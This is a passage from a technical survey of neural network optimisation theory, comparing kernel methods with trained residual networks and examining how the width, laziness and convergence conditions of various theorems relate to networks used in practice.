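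Theorem 2 of Allen-Zhu and Li applies to any kernel that does not depend on the target, and to any $n\le\frac1{1000}\binom{d_1}{k}$ training inputs. For at least 99% of the targets, the expected squared error is above $\alpha^2/16$ for every choice of coefficients $c_i$, even if they depend on the target. For comparison, ignoring only the composite signal gives an error of $\alpha^2$ per output.

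The proof uses Fourier coefficients and matrix rank. Take a single output and $d_1=d$. Every function on these inputs can be written uniquely as a weighted sum of products of coordinates, $f(x)=\sum_{S'}\lambda_{S'}\prod_{j\in S'}x_j$, where the weights $\lambda_{S'}$ are its Fourier coefficients. Different products are uncorrelated, so the expected squared error is the sum of squared differences between the coefficients of $f$ and the target. If the error is at most $\alpha^2/16$, then $\lambda_S$ is at least $\tfrac34\alpha$, and the squares of the other coefficients for sets of size $k$ sum to at most $\alpha^2/16$.

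For a kernel method, each coefficient is an inner product $\lambda_{S'}=\langle M_{S'},c\rangle$, where $c$ contains the $n$ numbers $c_i$. The vector $M_{S'}$ depends on the kernel and the training inputs but not on the target.

Suppose the method succeeds on $R$ targets $S_1,\dots,S_R$, using the coefficient vectors $c^{(1)},\dots,c^{(R)}$. Form the $R\times R$ matrix with entries $\langle M_{S_s},c^{(r)}\rangle$ and divide each row $r$ by its diagonal entry. The result is $I+E$, where the squares in each row of $E$ sum to at most

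$$\frac{\alpha^2/16}{(3\alpha/4)^2}=\frac19 .$$

The squares of all entries of $E$ thus sum to at most $R/9$, so at most $R/9$ of its singular values can be 1 or more. Therefore $I+E$ has rank at least $8R/9$. But the entries of $I+E$ are inner products of $n$-dimensional vectors, so its rank is at most $n$. Hence $R\le9n/8$. If $n$ is a thousandth of the number of targets, the method can succeed on at most about 0.11% of them.

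The same proof covers linear regression on any fixed list of $D$ features, with $D$ in place of $n$. Such a regression takes at least $D$ operations, so the result also gives a lower bound on running time. For suitable $k$, $d$ and $\alpha$, Allen-Zhu and Li show that the number of features would have to exceed the square of the residual network's running time.

### How the residual network compares

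For these targets, the residual network needs about $k^2d/\alpha^8$ examples, times a factor exponential in $k$, to reach an error of order $\alpha^4$. With $k$ constant and $\alpha$ of order $d^{-0.1}$, the network needs about $d^{1.8}$ examples, while any kernel method needs order $d^k$ examples. The separation doesn't depend on the doubtful bound (f) in the coupling lemma, because a final error of order $\alpha^3$ is still below $\alpha^2/16$ for small enough $\alpha$.

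The advantage appears only in high dimensions. For $k=5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, $k^2d/\alpha^8$ is less than a thousandth of $\binom d5$ only when $d$ exceeds about 4,200.

The targets are also easy for some other methods. When all inputs are coin flips, the average of $H_r(x)\,x_j$ is 1 for $j=i_r$ and 0 otherwise, so roughly $\log d$ examples are enough to find the set $S$. The product over $S$ is then a single known feature. *Backward Feature Correction* acknowledges that applying a kernel method twice can reproduce the residual network's result. A single kernel method fails because it cannot use what it learned about the base signal to build new features for the composite one.

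### Experiments on synthetic data

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the difference on inputs with 30 random entries of $\pm1$ and targets with 15 outputs. The base signal consists of the 15 products $x_1x_2,\,x_3x_4,\dots,x_{29}x_{30}$. The composite signal is the product of the first four of these, with alternating signs across the outputs. It therefore multiplies eight of the 30 inputs, which can be chosen in about 5.9 million ways.

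With $\alpha=0.3$, a model that ignores the composite signal has a total error of $15\times0.3^2=1.35$, so a model with a lower error has learned some of that signal.

They compared the three-layer residual network with fully connected networks of two and three layers, the tangent kernel, and the kernel method that trains only a network's last layer. They used 500 examples when training all layers and 1,000 when training only the hidden layers, because training the output layer as well gives a network more power. They ran each method at a range of widths for 800 passes through the data. For each method, they reported the learning rate and weight decay with the best test result.

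Only the residual network got below the threshold. The kernel methods remained far above it even at large widths.

A second experiment changed the target to $\beta F(x)+\alpha G(F(x))$, with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.3 and $\beta$ varied from 0 to 1. The residual network learned the composite signal when $\beta$ was larger than about $\alpha$, but learning it became practically impossible when $\beta$ was smaller. This supports the theorem's requirement that the base signal dominate, which is needed because the first layer has to learn $F$ before the second can use it.

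The fully connected networks also outperformed the kernels in these experiments, but Allen-Zhu and Li do not prove this advantage. They also leave open whether the residual network has a provable advantage over fully connected networks with two or three layers. The lower bound therefore shows that training two layers together can outperform kernels, but not that the skip connection is necessary.

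### What backward feature correction adds

*Backward Feature Correction* removes the error of order $\alpha^4$ that the three-layer theorem leaves and extends the argument to many layers. Its targets are compositions of quadratic functions, so an $L$-layer target is a polynomial of degree $2^L$. Layer $\ell$'s contribution has weight $\alpha_\ell$, and each weight must be much smaller than the one before. This condition, called the information gap, replaces the requirement that $\alpha$ be small.

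The paper illustrates the mechanism with the target

$$x_1^4+2x_2^4+0.1\,\big(x_1^4+2x_2^4+x_3^2\big)^2 .$$

If only the lower layers train, they learn the degree-4 polynomial that best fits the target. This polynomial usually differs from $x_1^4+2x_2^4$ because it also approximates part of the squared term. For example, it might be $(x_1^2+\sqrt{0.1}\,x_3^2)^2+2x_2^4$, which wrongly includes $x_3$. Once a higher layer learns the squared term, approximating it in the lower layers no longer reduces the error, and further training removes $x_3$ from their features.

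Suppose the first $\ell$ layers have reached an output error of $\varepsilon$. The squared error in the features of a lower layer $\ell'$ is then at most of order

$$\frac{\alpha_{\ell+1}^2+\varepsilon^2}{\alpha_{\ell'}^2}.$$

For example, let the weights of layers 2, 3 and 4 be 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Training up to layer 2 can leave an error of order 0.01 in that layer's features. Training layer 3 as well can reduce that error to order 0.0001.

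For targets with a suitable information gap, a variant of SGD reaches any error $\varepsilon$ with a number of examples polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$. Any kernel method needs $d^{\Omega(2^L)}$ examples or computing steps, even to reach an error as large as $d^{-0.01}$. If $L$ grows slowly with $d$, this lower bound exceeds every polynomial in $d$.

The theorem assumes much more than the three-layer theorem. The network uses quadratic activations instead of ReLU, and the inputs must come from a suitable distribution, such as a Gaussian or certain mixtures of Gaussians. The algorithm adds layers in stages and uses special regularisers. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that even repeated kernel methods would probably fail on these targets, but they do not prove it.

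They also looked for backward feature correction in a 34-layer wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. When they trained the first nine convolutional layers, froze them and then trained the rest, accuracy was 69.8%. When they froze only the first of the nine and kept training the other eight with the rest, accuracy rose to 79.9%, about the same as when they trained all the layers together. The correction was small, with an average correlation of 0.965 between the nine layers' weight vectors before and after it. Their correlation with the random starting weights was only 0.051, so this network was far from the kernel regime.

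### Newer separations

*Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) finds a similar gap for targets that depend on the input only through its projection onto one direction. If the target is a polynomial of degree $p$ whose lowest non-constant Hermite term has degree $s$, a two-layer network trained in two stages needs about $d^{s/2+2}$ examples, while a kernel method needs about $d^p$. For $p=10$ and $s=2$, these are about $d^3$ and $d^{10}$.

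*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) fixes the input dimension and lets the depth of the target grow. Composing a few simple layers can produce a function that oscillates very rapidly, and learning it with the tangent kernel may require exponentially more examples than learning it with the best possible method. The paper compares the kernel with that optimal method, not with a network trained by SGD, so it does not show that SGD achieves this gain.

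How much the difference matters depends on the data. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) found that the tangent kernel performed clearly worse than trained networks beyond about 1,000 examples on synthetic targets. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the gap did not appear until about 10,000 examples.

Networks may lose their advantage when they must succeed for every input distribution. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (Karchmer and Malach, 2025) shows that if mini-batch SGD can learn a target without assumptions about the distribution, then with high probability a polynomial number of random features can approximate that target. The number of features depends on how many steps SGD takes and on its numerical precision. *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models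 Inherently Distribution Dependent?* (Feldman, Kamath and Srebro, 2026) poses the general question as an open problem.

Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, finds that the advantage of learned features can persist. The inputs consist of $M$ blocks of $M^2$ bits each. Each block has a hidden rule requiring certain bits to have certain values, and the label is positive if at least one block satisfies its rule. A two-layer ReLU network learns these labels under every distribution in time $\exp\big(O(M^{2/3}\log^2(M/\varepsilon))\big)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error. A linear classifier on fixed features needs at least $2^{cM}$ features, for some constant $c>0$, to represent every such labelling exactly. This is consistent with Karchmer and Malach, whose random features only have to approximate the target.

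Barzilai counts Allen-Zhu and Li's result among those that assume a particular distribution. Their lower bound for kernels does assume one, but their guarantee for SGD holds for every distribution that satisfies the norm conditions. However, Allen-Zhu and Li's labels contain each part of the base signal almost directly, whereas Barzilai's network is trained on only a single yes-or-no label per input.

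Barzilai's training procedure is also far from the regime that the convergence proofs cover. Its first step moves hidden weights by 1, much more than their starting size, and makes a few units count particular bits. The procedure then freezes the hidden layer and trains only the output weights. Each hidden unit receives the bits of only one block, so the network's structure already matches the target's. The result does not settle whether ordinary SGD on a fully connected network has the same advantage.

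## How the theory's conditions compare with networks in use

CIFAR-10, a standard test for image classifiers, has 50,000 training photographs. Residual networks with 16 to 64 channels per layer fit them within an afternoon, and the convergence theorems ought to help explain why. The theorems' conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a network that violates them may still train well, but the theorems would not explain why it does.

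### Width and training time for 50,000 examples

For ReLU residual networks at branch scale $1/L$, the sufficient width grows like $n^{24}$, which is $6\times10^{112}$ for $n=50{,}000$. At scale $1/\sqrt L$, the extra factor $L^7$ raises this to about $10^{127}$ for 110 layers. A separation of $\delta=0.1$ between inputs multiplies both figures by a further $10^8$.

Gulcu also lists milder bounds, several of them for networks with one hidden layer. Without constants, eigenvalues and separations, they come to the following.

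| Setting | Order of width | Width for $n=50{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Residual, ReLU | $n^{24}$ | $6\times10^{112}$ |
| One hidden layer, ReLU, early bound | $n^6$ | $1.6\times10^{28}$ |
| One hidden layer, ReLU, later bound | $n^4$ | $6\times10^{18}$ |
| One hidden layer, smooth activation | $n^2$ | $2.5\times10^9$ |
| Residual, smooth activation, full-rank assumption | $n$ | 50,000 |

Only Gulcu's bound, in the last row, gives a width small enough to build. A single block of that width would still have 2.5 billion weights, over a thousand times as many as the whole 110-layer network that He and colleagues designed for CIFAR-10. The eigenvalue in the bound makes the required width even larger.

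The proofs require at least as many trained weights as numbers to fit, because otherwise the Gram matrix's smallest eigenvalue cannot be positive. This condition is much weaker than those in the theorems. With ten classes it means 500,000 weights, and the 110-layer network has about 1.7 million. The network is therefore over-parameterised in the ordinary sense, but not nearly to the degree the theorems require.

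The running times are just as far from those used in practice. For plain ReLU networks, the SGD theorem gives an upper bound of about $n^7L^2/\delta^2$ single-example gradients to reduce the loss by a constant factor. With 50,000 training examples, 19 layers and $\delta=0.1$, this is about $3\times10^{37}$. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song trained a 19-layer network on CIFAR-10 for about 160 passes through the data, or 8 million gradients.

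They concede that their polynomials are too large for direct use in practice. They did not try to optimise the exponents, and they knew of several improvements that would have complicated the proof. The rows for smooth activations lend some support to their view that most of the size comes from the ReLU's kink. The sharper bound on weight movement derived earlier lowers $n^{24}$ to $n^{21}$, but that is still about $5\times10^{98}$, so better bookkeeping would have to reduce the exponents much further to reach practical widths.

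### How far trained weights move

The radius of about $10^{-8}$ in the earlier ten-layer example is tiny compared with the starting matrices' spectral norm of 2.8. The weights in Li and Liang's small networks stayed fairly close to their starting values, but large image classifiers behave differently.

*Backward Feature Correction* gives the clearest figure, a correlation of 0.051 between trained and starting weight vectors in a wide residual network. A vector with that correlation is at least about 99.9% of the starting vector's length away from it, however long the trained vector is. For an input in a random direction, two weight vectors with correlation $c$ give opposite signs, and so different activations, with probability $\arccos(c)/\pi$. At $c=0.051$ this is 48%, close to the 50% expected if the weights were redrawn at random. A 1% share would require a correlation of 0.9995. Real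 inputs to a layer do not point in random directions, so 48% is a rough guide, but no plausible correction would reduce it to the small share that coupling needs.

Weight decay accounts for some of this movement. Practitioners usually shrink all weights slightly at every step, but the convergence theorems for residual networks leave this out. With a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and a decay strength of $10^{-4}$, decay shrinks the starting weights to about $e^{-3}$, or 5%, of their original size over 30,000 steps, whatever the data.

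Depth can also increase the relative movement. Cont, Rossier and Xu (2023), in *Convergence and Regularization Properties of Gradient Descent for Deep Residual Networks*, trained networks with 8 to 1,024 layers from starting weights of various sizes. They fixed the branch scale at $L^{-a}$ and found that the trained weights were also roughly $L^{-a}$ in size, however small they started. At branch scale $1/\sqrt L$, weights that start at size $1/L$ grow by a factor of about $\sqrt L$, or 32 for 1,024 layers.

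*The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (Chizat, 2026) reports a more recent measurement, on a network with 1,000 blocks of 1,000 units each. The training data was only ten random input–output pairs in ten dimensions. After 100 steps of gradient descent, the loss was close to zero and individual weights had moved by an amount of order 1. So having a million hidden units is not enough to keep the weights near their initial values.

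Allen-Zhu, Li and Song found the loss surface well behaved even outside the permitted radius. They plotted it at six stages between the 5th and the 160th pass through CIFAR-10, with further plots for CIFAR-100 and for noisy labels. Following the negative gradient lowered the loss each time, without any need for methods that escape saddle points. Any smooth function falls along its negative gradient if the step is short enough, so the more informative evidence is that the drop was still substantial late in training. The proofs do not explain why the surface remains well behaved so far outside the radius.

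### The lazy-training criticism

The weights in these proofs barely move, which could be because the networks are wide or because of how the proofs scale the output. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) examines this question. It defines training as lazy when the model behaves like its linear approximation at the starting weights, and shows that a large enough output scale makes almost any model lazy, provided its starting output is close to zero.

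One weight is enough to see why. Let the model's output be $s(w^2-1)$ with $w=1$ at the start, so that the output is 0, and let the target be 1. Training has to reach $w=\sqrt{1+1/s}$. For $s=1$ this is 1.41, and the slope $2sw$ grows by 41% on the way. For $s=100$ it is 1.005 and the slope changes by only 0.5%, so the model is almost linear over the whole of training. In general, if the model is $s\,f(w)$ and the starting error is $r$, then

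$$\text{distance moved}\approx\frac{|r|}{s\,|f'|},\qquad \text{relative change of slope}\approx\frac{|r|\,|f''|}{s\,(f')^2}.$$

The starting output matters because a large $s$ multiplies it too. If $w$ starts at 2, the output is $3s$, and $w$ has to fall nearly to 1 however large $s$ is.

Suppose a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units has output $\frac sm\sum_ja_j\,\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle)$, with all weights of order 1. The scaling in the convergence proofs corresponds to $s=\sqrt m$, which is 1,000 for a million units. With random signs, the starting output is of order $s/\sqrt m=1$, so the condition on the starting output holds well enough. Widening the network under this convention also raises the output scale $s$. Larger starting weights have a similar effect, because doubling the weights in both layers of a ReLU network quadruples its output. The 2018 paper illustrates this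 with a two-layer network that becomes lazy as the variance of its starting weights grows.

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) separate the two effects in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*. They study deep networks without activation functions, in a limit where the width, the input dimension and the number of examples grow in proportion. Under neural tangent kernel scaling, the change in the hidden features shrinks like one over the square root of the width, so a network 100 times as wide changes its features a tenth as much. Under mean-field or maximal-update scaling, which makes the output smaller, the change is the same at every width. Wider networks also learn faster with mean-field scaling, and the best learning rate hardly depends on width. With neural tangent kernel scaling, wider networks can learn more slowly, and the best learning rate has to be found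 again for each size. The theory predicts the loss at each step in the limit, but it doesn't prove that the loss reaches zero.

The criticism is that fast convergence is easy to achieve, since rescaling the output produces it in almost any model, and that it comes with hidden features that barely change. Chizat recalls that the 2018 paper described this regime as inferior for that reason. The criticism is not about whether the convergence theorems are correct.

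The outputs can change completely even when the weights stay within a small radius, but this does not answer the objection, because the same is true of a linear model. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song have a better answer in the later three-layer residual network, which outperforms every kernel method on some functions. Few units in its first hidden layer flip, yet its second hidden layer receives almost entirely new features. The weights can therefore move only a little and the network can still learn features, if the output scale allows it. I think the criticism stands for the deep networks trained on a fixed data set.

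### Very deep networks that do change their features

Chizat's 2026 paper treats residual networks in which the weights are free to move. It separates two numbers that the earlier proofs set equal, the length $D$ of the hidden state and the number $M$ of units in each block. A block is

$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\frac{s}{LM}\sum_{j=1}^M\phi(h_{\ell-1},z_{\ell,j}),$$

where $z_{\ell,j}$ contains the weights of one unit and $\phi$ is that unit's contribution. A unit can be an ordinary neuron or an attention head of a transformer.

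There are $LM$ units in the whole network. At the start their random contributions largely cancel, so together they move the hidden state by only about $s/\sqrt{LM}$. The changes from training add up instead, so to change the hidden state by order 1, each unit's weights have to move by about $1/s$. For 100 blocks of 100 units, and without constants:

| Scale $s$ | Movement of each unit's weights | Random part of the hidden state |
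|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 |

At $s=1$ the weights move as far as their initial size. As $s$ grows, each block becomes nearly linear in its weights, which Chizat calls the lazy ODE regime. The network's output can still depend non-linearly on the weights, because the signal passes through many blocks. The last row, $s=\sqrt{LM}$, is the largest scale at which the signal stays bounded at initialisation. It corresponds to the familiar branch scale of $1/\sqrt L$, so the scale that seemed less restrictive in the stability proofs is the lazier one.

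For $s=1$ and a fixed $D$, Theorem 1 compares the network with an ideal one that has infinitely many blocks and infinitely many units in each. The hidden state of the ideal network follows a differential equation,

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=\mathbb E\,\phi\big(h,Z(t)\big),$$

in which $t$ runs from 0 to 1 through the depth and $Z(t)$ is a random unit at that depth. A real network solves this equation approximately. Each block is one step of length $1/L$, and the average over its $M$ units stands in for the expected value. After any fixed number of gradient steps, the two networks differ with high probability by at most

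$$C\left(\frac1L+\frac1{\sqrt{LM}}\right),$$

up to logarithms. The second term contains only the product $LM$. Units in different blocks average out each other's randomness just as units in the same block do, so a very deep network behaves as if it were infinitely wide even when $M=1$. In the toy experiment above, $0.15/L+0.22/\sqrt{LM}$ fits the error after 100 steps. For 100 blocks this gives 0.024 with one unit per block and 0.004 with 100.

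The constant $C$ depends on $D$ and on the total training time, so the theorem does not cover indefinitely long training. It shows that the real network behaves as the ideal one does, but not that the ideal network's loss goes to zero.

With larger $s$ the real network instead approaches a linearised version of the differential equation. Theorem 2 bounds the distance by a constant times

$$\frac1s+\frac1L+\frac s{\sqrt{LM}} .$$

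A small $s$ leaves the blocks too non-linear for this comparison, and a large $s$ amplifies the random start. The best choice for the network in the table is $s=10$, and even then the bound is about 0.2 times the constant.

#### The critical scale

In practice $D$ is large as well, and then the scale at which features change most depends on it. Chizat works this out for blocks with a layer of input weights and a layer of output weights. Let the entries of the output weights have standard deviation $\sigma_v$, with the factor $1/(LM)$ in front of the sum as before, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate of the input weights. Near the start,

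$$\text{rate of change of a unit's input}\approx\eta\,\frac{\sigma_v}{\sqrt D},\qquad \text{resulting rate of loss decrease}\approx\eta\,\frac{\sigma_v^2}{D}.$$

Stable training limits the rate at which the loss can fall to about 1. For large $\sigma_v$ this limits $\eta$ to $D/\sigma_v^2$, and a unit's input then changes at a rate of only $\sqrt D/\sigma_v$. At ten times the critical value $\sigma_v=\sqrt D$, the features change a tenth as fast. The critical branch scale is therefore

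$$\frac{\sqrt D}{LM}.$$

Training becomes lazy at any scale larger than the critical one. A smaller scale still lets the features change, but it wastes units, because two units in a block that start with the same input weights stay practically identical throughout training. If $M=D$, the scale $1/\sqrt L$ exceeds the critical scale by a factor of $\sqrt L$, so features in a 100-block network change about ten times more slowly than they would at the critical scale.

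The convergence proofs at branch scale $1/L$ can still be lazy, because they compute the output from the hidden state differently than Chizat does. In those proofs, a tiny aligned change in the hidden state is enough to move the output by 1. Chizat's output is an average over the $D$ entries of the hidden state, each of order 1, so moving it by 1 means changing every entry by about 1, and the features must change.

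Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters at scale. Chizat cites experiments from 2025 in which transformers performed best on language modelling with a branch scale of this non-lazy kind, and $1/\sqrt L$ appeared to do worse.

### Faster convergence of the outputs

When $D$ also grows, Chizat's bound on the hidden states for gradient descent with clipping becomes $1/L+\sqrt{D/(LM)}$, up to constants and logarithms. The bound is tight in experiments with 2,100 small networks. For $L=100$ and $D=M=1{,}000$ it gives 0.11, a fairly weak guarantee for a network of that size.

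The outputs do better. Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets*, prove for convex losses that the output error is at most of order

$$\frac1L+\frac1{\sqrt{LM}}+\frac D{LM}.$$

In the same example, this is 0.023. The hidden state can have errors in $D$ directions, and its total error combines them all, which makes it larger by a factor of $\sqrt D$, but the output depends on only a few of them. The last term is the square of the hidden-state error and remains because the network is nonlinear.

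Gibson and Reisinger weight output errors by how much the loss curves in each direction. For squared loss, this gives the usual Euclidean distance. In a language model, most words in the vocabulary are implausible at any given point, so errors in their scores get little weight. The proof requires a smooth activation function, clipped gradients, and $D$ to be at most of order $M$ and at most of order $LM^{2/3}$.

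The bound can also guide the choice of a network's shape. If we add a term of $1/\sqrt D$ for the finite length of the hidden state, a network with $P$ weights has an error of order $P^{-1/5}$ when $D$ and $M$ are both proportional to $L^2$. Ten billion weights would then go into about 100 blocks with $D=M=10{,}000$. If we judged the network by its hidden states instead, the best rate would be $P^{-1/6}$, and the same number of weights would achieve it with $L$, $D$ and $M$ all about 2,150. Gibson and Reisinger observe that the first shape is close to that of large models in use.

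As in Chizat's theorem, the number of training steps is fixed. The result describes how closely a finite network follows its limit but does not establish whether the limit fits the data.

### Zero loss at large depth

Cont and colleagues do prove that the loss becomes small, and their weights need not stay near the start. The blocks are $h+L^{-1/2}\sigma(Wh)$ with a smooth activation such as tanh, and all hidden states have the same length $d$ as the inputs and targets. Theorem 3.5 bounds the loss $F_t$ after $t$ steps of gradient descent by

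$$F_t\le\Big(e^{-c\,S_t}+C\,\frac{S_t}{L}\Big)F_0,$$

where $S_t$ is the sum of the learning rates so far. The constant $c$ is at most $1/(32n)$, and $C$ depends on $d$ but not on $L$. The first term falls exponentially. The second is an error that only greater depth removes, so at a fixed depth the theorem does not bring the loss to zero. It brings it below any chosen $\varepsilon$ if the network is deep enough.

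Cont and colleagues give the sufficient depth as order $1/\varepsilon$ and the number of steps as order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The theorem as printed does not quite establish this, because it limits $S_t$ to $(\log L)/d$, so the exponential term can fall only to $L^{-c/d}$, which shrinks very slowly with depth. But the proof still works with a larger multiple of $\log L$ if $L is large enough. Choosing $S_t=(\log L)/c$ makes the bound of order $(\log L)/L$, which restores the claimed depth up to a logarithmic factor.

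The assumptions on the data are severe. All inputs have length 1, and the inner product of any two must be below $1/(8n)$ in absolute value. Each row of their matrix of inner products then has a 1 on the diagonal and other entries whose absolute values add up to less than $\tfrac18$, so the inputs must be linearly independent. This requires $d$ to be at least $n$. Under the theorem, the width can stay constant as the depth grows, but it must be at least the number of examples. CIFAR-10 does not meet this condition, because its 50,000 training images have only 3,072 entries each and so cannot be linearly independent. Adding a linear layer before the network would not help, since it cannot make dependent vectors independent.

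The starting loss must also be at most about $3\times10^{-8}/(n^2d)$, even for the most favourable constants. Even with $n=d=10$, the starting outputs must be within about $10^{-5}$ of the targets. A very deep network initially returns its input almost unchanged because its weights start at size $1/L$, so the targets must nearly equal the inputs. Cont and colleagues acknowledge that the result is local and argue that a global one cannot be obtained in this generality because bad local minima exist. In their experiments, the number of steps grew in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ at a constant learning rate, so the predicted convergence rate seems to hold under broader conditions than the theory requires.

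### Convergence without a fixed neighbourhood

Wang's theorem does not guarantee zero loss, but in return it covers architectures such as transformers. It applies to full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss. The blocks must have convergent power series and grow no faster than polynomials, and activations such as tanh and GELU meet both conditions. The inputs must come from a distribution with a density, while the labels can be anything.

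Only one layer has to be wide. For a transformer, it is enough that the last feedforward block has more than $nd$ units, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the dimension of the inputs and outputs. For CIFAR-10 images, that is about 154 million units, which is far from practical, but Wang does not claim that the bound is sharp.

The remaining condition controls where gradient descent can go. Let $w^*$ be some point where the gradient of the loss $F$ vanishes. At every $w$ within a radius $R$ of it where the gradient's length exceeds a tolerance $g$, the theorem requires

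$$\langle\nabla F(w),\,w-w^*\rangle\ge-\rho\,\|\nabla F(w)\|^2 .$$

For a convex function, $\rho=0$ works because the negative gradient never points away from a minimiser. A positive $\rho$ allows a step to move away from $w^*$, but only in proportion to the squared gradient norm. Each step, if short enough, also lowers the loss by at least $\tfrac12\eta\|\nabla F\|^2$, so the sum of all $\eta\|\nabla F\|^2$ is at most $2F_0$. The squared distance to $w^*$ can therefore grow by at most $(4\rho+2)F_0$ in total. This bound replaces the movement bound in the older proofs and does not require the weights to stay near their starting values.

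Every loss with a continuous gradient satisfies the condition with $\rho=R/g$, but this choice may permit only a very small learning rate. With $F_0=1$ and $g=0.01$, it gives a radius of about 400, and the permitted learning rate is the inverse of a polynomial in the radius. Wang shows that under a standard random initialisation, and with further assumptions on the loss and the tolerance, the learning rate depends on the depth and the narrow dimensions of the weight matrices but not on the largest width.

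Under these conditions, and for almost every starting point, gradient descent reaches a region where the gradient is no longer than $g$. Until then the loss satisfies

$$F_{t+1}\le\Big(1-\eta\,\frac{\mu_t}{n}\Big)F_t,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix at the current weights and the learning rate is small enough. (Wang also allows a negligible adjustment of the blocks' scales and excludes finitely many learning rates.) Wang proves only that $\mu_t$ is positive at every step, without the fixed lower bound that coupling provides near initialisation. If $\eta\mu_t/n$ shrank like $\tfrac14,\tfrac19,\tfrac1{16}$ and so on, the product of all the factors would be ½, and the bound would never promise more than a halving of the loss.

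For the same reason, we can infer little about the loss from a small gradient. A gradient of size $g$ implies $F\le ng^2/(2\mu)$, which is $2.5/\mu$ for 50,000 examples and $g=0.01$. Wang proves that every exact stationary point outside an exceptional set of measure zero fits all the training data. Gradient descent almost surely never lands in that set, but it can still converge towards a point inside it.
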